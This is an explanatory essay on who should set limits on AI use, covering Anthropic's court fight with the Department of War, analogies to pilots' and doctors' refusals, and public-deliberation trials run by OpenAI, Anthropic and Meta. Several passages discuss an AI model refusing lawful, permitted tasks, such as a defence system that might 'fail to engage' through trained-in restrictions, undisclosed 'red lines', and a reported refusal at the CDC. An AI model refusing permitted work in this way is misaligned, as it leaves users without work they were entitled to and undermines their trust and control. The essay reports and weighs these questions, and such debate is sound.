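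On the other side, Congress can't approve every use of every tool, and it has given the department wide discretion over what it buys. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the panel had been reluctant to let judges manage how the department gets its AI during an active war.

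Congress could settle both of Anthropic's points. It could require a human decision before any AI-guided weapon kills someone, and a warrant before an agency uses AI to compile profiles of Americans. If it debated those limits and rejected them, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the law had not caught up. Either result would bind every supplier. A company's own limits offer no such assurance, because the company can negotiate them away. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions by the time talks broke down.

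### Choosing another supplier and punishing the old one

Even if suppliers should not limit lawful uses, that alone does not entitle the government to punish one that does. Lin repeatedly acknowledged that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else, but she objected to everything the government did beyond that.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Before Anthropic sued, Lawfare had argued that the government could not impose such a boycott or call a company a risk for refusing its preferred terms. Lin agreed with both points, although the Washington court has since upheld the label under the broader statute.

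Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. A customer may, within limits, drop a supplier whose behaviour it dislikes. But the president and Hegseth denounced Anthropic in public and cut it off from other firms. Lin thought this was meant to deter other companies, and a government that tries to deter the public from doing something is acting as a sovereign. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

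The majority in Washington saw less harm in the designation. They thought that ending the contract in the ordinary way, for the same stated reasons, would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. They also noted that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion, and accepted that ending all use of Claude was more practical than reviewing its uses one system at a time. This is a reasonable defence of removing Claude from military systems, but not of the boycott, which was not before the court.

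Punishment of this kind also weakens the democratic argument, because voters who judge how officials use AI depend partly on warnings from the companies that build it. In Lin's court, 38 employees of leading AI firms warned that the measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology. The democratic argument depends on officials being accountable, and they may become less accountable if a supplier can lose its business for saying publicly that its model is not fit for a task.

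### A supplier that can alter the model

The department's most practical worry was that a supplier with strong views might build them into the product. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". A commander who discovered a restriction during a missile attack would not have time to find another supplier.

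Part of this fear rested on a mistaken claim in Michael's risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it can't access or change a model once the military has installed it. To alter the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government later dropped the claim about installed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

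The remaining worry is that testing would miss some restrictions. At the appeal hearing in May, a government lawyer said the department feared future "red lines" that it would not know about, Law&Crime reports. In July the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026). The concern has some merit, because testers can try thousands of requests and still miss the one combination of circumstances in which a model refuses. The Washington court also cited past refusals, though the best documented one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

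However, if the department can't tell what a model will do, an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't solve the problem, because a supplier that signs it could still hide a restriction or produce a model that fails by accident. Lin wrote that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into their products. The National Law Review adds that on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

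A contract could deal with most of the legitimate concern. The supplier would disclose every restriction it had deliberately trained into the model and promise not to change the model after the department accepted it. The department would keep its own copy of the model and have a second supplier for anything urgent. The supplier would not have to approve of every lawful use, because a commander most needs to know in advance what the system will refuse.

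### When pilots and doctors refuse

Professionals often refuse to do lawful things, and few people see this as a threat to democracy. American aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of an aircraft. If ice is building up on the wings, neither the airline's managers nor a senator on board can order the captain to take off. The captain is judging whether the flight is safe, not whether the journey is worthwhile.

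Doctors can also refuse work because of its purpose. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids members to take part in executions. In February 2006, two anaesthetists withdrew from the execution of Michael Morales in California hours before it was due, after learning that they might have to step in if he woke up. The state called off the execution. A court had approved it and state law allowed it, but nobody could force the doctors to take part.

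Anthropic's limits resemble both kinds of refusal. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly like the captain's, because Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for the task. If that is a claim about engineering, tests could disprove it, and a better model might remove the objection. Its objection to mass surveillance was closer to the doctors', because a more capable model would make the surveillance more effective and the objection stronger.

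But a company differs from a professional in three ways. A captain refuses one flight after looking at the weather, whereas Anthropic wrote a standing rule for operations it would never see. Doctors and pilots also answer to someone for their refusals. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who abandons a patient, and an airline can question a captain who keeps cancelling flights without good reason. Anthropic wrote its own code and alone judged whether it had applied it properly. Finally, a doctor who refuses declines to do something personally, while Anthropic was restricting what soldiers and analysts could do with a tool they had bought.

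The law can limit professional refusal without abolishing it. North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it might discipline doctors who helped with executions, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that it could not, because the legislature had required a doctor to be present. The ruling stopped a professional body from blocking a policy that elected representatives had chosen, but it did not force any particular doctor to take part.

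A similar rule for AI suppliers would let a company decline specified uses if it did so openly, before signing, and helped the customer move to another supplier. Anthropic did much of this in February. A company could not hide a restriction or decide case by case during an operation which uses to allow. If every capable supplier declined the same use, the government could ask Congress for the power to compel one of them, and Congress would then have to vote on whether to allow the use.

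## Letting the public decide

Congress could settle the argument between Anthropic and the Department of War by passing a law, and voters could then reward or punish the members who passed it. Some people think this gives the public too little say over a technology that changes several times between elections, so they propose panels of randomly chosen citizens or direct public votes on the rules. AI companies have asked thousands of people how a model should behave, but none of their main trials let the public decide who may use one.

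### Who takes part and what they decide

| Form | Who takes part | What they decide | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Any rule the constitution allows | Yes, until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Usually one yes-or-no question | Depends on the country's law |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen people who hear evidence and discuss it | Recommendations on a set subject | Rarely |
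| Opinion survey | A sample of people, usually without discussion | Nothing; they report their views | No |
| Public input invited by a company | People the company recruits | Answers to the company's questions | Only if the company commits itself |

A country can combine a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2016 Ireland convened 99 citizens and a judge to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. The assembly had time to study the question and recommended a change. Parliament then drafted an amendment, which 66% of voters approved in a binding referendum in 2018.

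Voters could also decide some questions about access to AI. New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, which would need the support of two-thirds of the people voting on it. If approved, the amendment would make it harder for the state to restrict computing, but it would not determine which security researchers get access to a restricted model.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

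In May 2023, six days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It said it did not yet know how to arrange this. OpenAI also called for strong public oversight of decisions about deploying the most powerful systems, which would arguably include decisions about access.

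OpenAI then offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test democratic procedures. It also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is the company's rulebook for how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller trial, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the choice. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

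The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose the requests and used its own model to work out what the rules implied. OpenAI's staff also made the final decisions. They adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, and they didn't ask the participants to check the final proposals. OpenAI was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, which users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over the "bounds" that OpenAI had said people should decide.

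### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 Americans to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or meaningless, which left 275.

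A simple majority vote could have let one large group outvote everyone else. To prevent this, the organisers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. If 95% of one group agree but only 40% of the other, the score is 0.38, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree. The cut-off for the constitution was about 0.723.

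Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized impartiality and people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model was less biased in all nine categories the researchers tested. Public input therefore doesn't seem to have made the model worse, though Anthropic hadn't asked the public about anything as dangerous as hacking.

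One participant proposed an access rule, that AI "should be restricted from those with a criminal record", but the organisers removed it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the trial, gives the removal as an example of a subjective decision with which reasonable people could disagree. The organisers probably removed the rule because training principles can shape a model's answers but can't control who opens an account. To let the public decide on access, Anthropic would have had to ask a different question and give the answer to the staff who approve customers.

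### Meta's forums

Meta has involved more people than either company. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that more than 6,000 people in 32 countries took part in its first full forum, on bullying in virtual worlds. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed. Participants read arguments on both sides, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without the discussions, so the researchers could see what difference the discussions made.

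Some of the questions were about what people should be allowed to use chatbots for, such as romantic relationships. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft, asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the six companies.

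In the same month, Meta asked 319 Americans who should decide how people use AI glasses, which can record and analyse whatever the wearer sees. The table shows the share who supported each answer after discussion (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Participants rated each answer separately, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
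|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 67.9% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
| The workplace or school | Not asked | 80.4% | Not asked |
| Governments | 38.9% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| The AI assistant | 19.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Nobody; there should be no rules | 24.3% | 17.4% | 45.4% |

Discussion reduced support for having no rules in public from 35.8% to 24.3%. Support for government control in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but mainly because fewer people were undecided, and the average rating barely moved.

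These results are a weak guide for models that can hack, because someone being filmed by a stranger can object or walk away, but a patient can't avoid an attack on a hospital's computers. The results do suggest that who people want to decide depends on the setting, so a company can't treat support for individual choice at home as support for unrestricted access to everything.

### How much power the public had

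*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six levels for measuring how much power a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. The last column of the table applies these levels to a developer's rules on who may use a hacking model.

| Level | What the public does | Applied to access |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer writes the rules alone |
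| L1 | Advises | A panel makes suggestions, and the developer decides what to do with them |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision | The panel's rules apply unless the developer vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer must apply the panel's rules |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A panel meets whenever a new model passes a set threshold |
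| L5 | Also controls the process | Democratic bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues grade Anthropic's constitution trial L1. It is above L0 because the public's statements changed how the company trained a research model, and Anthropic later used one of the statements in a model it released. It falls short of L2 because Anthropic didn't decide beforehand how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to use the result would have raised the trial to L3. Ovadya and colleagues also grade Meta's forums L1. OpenAI's 2025 trial appears to belong there too, since internal reviewers chose which changes to make.

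The levels measure how much power a company gives up, but not how well the public is represented. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta must obey those rulings. But Meta did not design the board to represent its users. A board of security experts that could overturn Anthropic's refusals would also score L4 without giving the public any say. Ovadya and colleagues therefore grade the quality of a process separately, including whether its members are representative and well informed.

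### What people say in polls

In February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's terms, the think tank ITIF polled Americans on whether companies should limit how people use their products. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies have a responsibility to do so, even if the government wants to use the products differently. When the question described the trade-off, 53% would let AI companies restrict use.

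Hegseth had argued that the American people should decide, not unelected executives. Judging by the poll, many Americans were content for executives to set some limits. But a poll doesn't authorise anyone to set them, because Anthropic didn't have to follow the result and respondents could not later withdraw their permission.

Other polls found strong demand for AI regulation and little faith that the government will do it well, which are compatible views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group and education level share that doubt.

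What people think of a regulator also depends on who is in office. In February, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Some respondents were probably judging the Republican administration. An access agency that answered only to the president would lose the trust of a different half of the country each time the presidency changed parties.

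### Proposals for giving the public more power

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposes that officials share decisions with ordinary people through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. The public would have some control of the agenda and would keep working with officials between elections. That control would have changed the companies' trials considerably. Anthropic's participants, for example, could suggest rules for a chatbot but couldn't insist on discussing who gets to use it.

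Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, want everyone whom AI affects to help govern it. They give four reasons:

- People should have a say in public decisions that affect them.
- Models trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities.
- A few controllers could narrow what everybody else gets to know and think about.
- The data that AI depends on comes from the public in the first place.

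The "right to AI" proposed by Mushkani and colleagues is a right to help set the rules rather than a right of access, so a community could use it to restrict a model. They suggest local AI councils and public audits. A local council makes sense for a system that sorts a city's welfare claims. It is less suitable for a hacking model, because a researcher approved by one city could use it to attack computers in any other.

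In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, by research organisations or through petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore all three, but then it could not sell its models to the federal government under contracts that require adopting one of them.

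The council would decide how models behave, not who may use them, but it could still have considerable power over what they are used for. If all three constitutions required models to refuse mass surveillance, the Department of War could not buy a model that would do it under such a contract. Hegseth's objection to executives would then apply to the council, because voters could not remove its members either. The council would have a better answer to that objection than Anthropic does if Congress had created it by law, since Congress could also abolish it.

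The same kind of council could choose rules on access if it were given a different remit. Federal contracts might again give developers the incentive, but a developer that earned enough from private customers could do without them. A law that applied to every developer would cover those developers too.

### Speed, secrecy and manipulation

The 2023 forum on chatbots took one weekend, but its report came out more than five months later, in April 2024. If a forum had met when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and taken as long to report, its results would have appeared in November, after at least one newer version had gone on sale. Frazier's council would be even slower at first because of the three-month briefing.

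A public body can avoid much of this delay by making rules about abilities instead of named models. It might decide that any model able to break into a major browser should go only to defenders at first, for at most 90 days. Officials could then apply the rule to a new model on the day tests showed it had this ability. They would still need emergency powers for dangers nobody had foreseen.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with public participation, since an assembly can't publish the details of an unrepaired flaw. But ordinary people sometimes handle confidential evidence, as American grand juries do when they hear evidence in secret before deciding whether to charge someone with a crime. Most choices about access also don't require secret information. For example, people can decide how much risk to hospitals to accept without learning how to attack one.

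Anthropic's trial gives some support to the objection that most people know too little to decide. In early tests, people were confused and submitted off-topic statements, so the organisers admitted only those who had read about or discussed generative AI. That excluded some of the people with the least influence over AI. Meta's forums dealt with the same problem by giving participants information and access to experts.

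Whoever provides the information can steer the result. In Meta's forum on AI glasses, software managed the discussions, and more than half of the participants consulted a chatbot that answered from the briefing materials. A company could tilt such a system without lying, by making the case for wide access slightly more vivid than the case against it. An advisory committee vetted Meta's materials, which helps, but Meta still organised the event.

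Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that companies can keep contentious matters off a public forum's agenda and use the event as publicity. They want people outside the process to be able to challenge a company's decisions, which requires independent information, the means to organise and a separation of powers. A security researcher denied access by a developer could then publicise the refusal and take it to an independent reviewer without waiting to be invited to a forum.

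Random selection gives some protection against manipulation, because lobbyists can't know in advance whom to influence. But the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't. The polling company interviewed 16,344 people for Meta's 2023 forum, and 9.4% of them took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but it can't fully correct for a stronger interest in technology among participants.

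An open vote can fail because too few people take part. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to follow the result if 30% took part. In December 2012 it asked them whether to end these votes. Fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users voted, and most of them opposed the change, but Facebook ended the votes anyway because turnout was below 30%.

### Majorities that shut others out

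Anthropic's scoring rule gave each opinion group a near-veto, but it might not have protected a smaller minority. Suppose group A has 600 members and group B has 400, and a proposed ban on people with criminal records wins 90% of the first group and 85% of the second. Multiplying the two shares gives a score of 0.765, and the proposal passes. But 120 people voted against it, and they could include all 50 participants who have a criminal record and would lose their access.

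The rule can't detect this because it groups people by how they vote on all the statements, not by how much each decision would harm them. As Cohen and Suzor point out, a majority may fail to recognise a threat that mainly affects a marginalised group. Citizens might also vote to reserve a medical model for common diseases.

Democracies usually deal with this by protecting some rights from an ordinary vote. A law on access could forbid exclusion by race or religion, and require evidence that a particular conviction makes someone dangerous. Courts would enforce those limits against the assembly as well as the developer. Libertarians may reply that people should make their own choices unless they harm others. Ovadya and colleagues largely agree, and say the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a decision substantially affects third parties who can't opt out. Access to a hacking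 model fits that description much better than access to a writing assistant.

### Rules from the public, cases for an agency

The best reply to several of these objections is to have the public set the criteria and an agency decide individual applications. An assembly could decide that independent researchers may apply on the same terms as companies, and that small hospitals come before security vendors when the agency is short of reviewers. It could also decide how much extra risk of a major attack to accept in return for more repairs. If a legislature adopted those rules, the agency could decide on an applicant within days, using confidential evidence where necessary.

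This works only if the criteria are specific. If an assembly copied the "clear public benefit" test that OpenAI uses for its biology models, the agency would make the real choices and the public would have little control. The criteria can also be too detailed, so that an honest applicant fails on a technicality.

The public would also need to find out what the agency had done. Each year the assembly could read a random sample of decisions, with names and dangerous details removed, and say which ones it thought were wrong. If members thought the agency had wrongly refused many independent researchers, for instance, they could propose a clearer rule. They would not reopen the cases, because rejected applicants would already have had an appeal.

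### Which public counts

Each company chose a different public for its trials. Anthropic recruited Americans. OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries who could read English. About a third of them lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Meta picked four countries with many Meta users for its 2023 forum. Huang and colleagues argue that organisers should define the public explicitly, since one country's views are not universal.

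Two well-known principles are used to decide who should have a say. The all-affected principle, which Mushkani and colleagues support, includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes only the people whom the law binds. The US directive of June 2026 that cut off access for foreign nationals shows the difference. A Canadian hospital that lost access to Claude Fable was clearly affected, but the directive bound Anthropic and placed no legal duty on the hospital.

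The all-subjected principle has a strong rationale. A government can punish people who disobey its laws, so the people bound by those laws need some control over that power. The principle also produces a fairly definite list of people, but that list doesn't match the American electorate. Foreigners who live in the United States must obey its laws but can't vote in federal elections. American export rules can also bind a foreign company that passes controlled technology to someone else.

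The principle's main weakness is that it lets a country ignore serious harm to outsiders. If American voters agreed to publish a hacking model that endangered every hospital in Canada, Canadians would have no grounds under the principle to object to being left out of the vote. The all-affected principle avoids that result, but it is hard to apply. A model that can break into any major operating system affects almost everyone with a computer, including criminals who hope to use it. Who is affected also depends on which option wins, so nobody could list all the eligible voters in advance.

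These problems are less serious if having a say does not always mean having a vote. The people a law binds could elect the legislature that makes it. Foreigners who stand to lose or gain a lot could have weaker rights, such as notice before a change, a chance to object and an explanation. A Canadian hospital could use those rights without American officials having to count every affected person in the world.

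### Countries that depend on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence. If attackers use them and a country's defenders can't, its hospitals and power companies fall behind. Yet the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models. When Claude Fable went offline in June, businesses and government users in allied countries usually had no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

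In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to American AI technology and limited the computing power that most other countries could import. Some allies were among the restricted countries and objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and did not replace it, so there were no published exceptions for allies when it cut off foreign users in 2026.

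Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee might let named hospitals and security agencies keep a model for 30 days while the two governments discuss a problem, even if ordinary foreign users lost it at once. People in those states would then have some influence through their own elected governments, without a vote in American elections. Guarantees would do less for people whose government doesn't represent them, or whose country has little to offer in return.

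Even allies may not trust such a guarantee in a crisis. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny service. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own system, Galileo.

Most countries cannot build an equivalent to Claude Mythos, so Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest pooling resources within a region and keeping open-weight models in reserve. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict later versions. A country that relied on them for new abilities would therefore depend on another government that its citizens do not elect.
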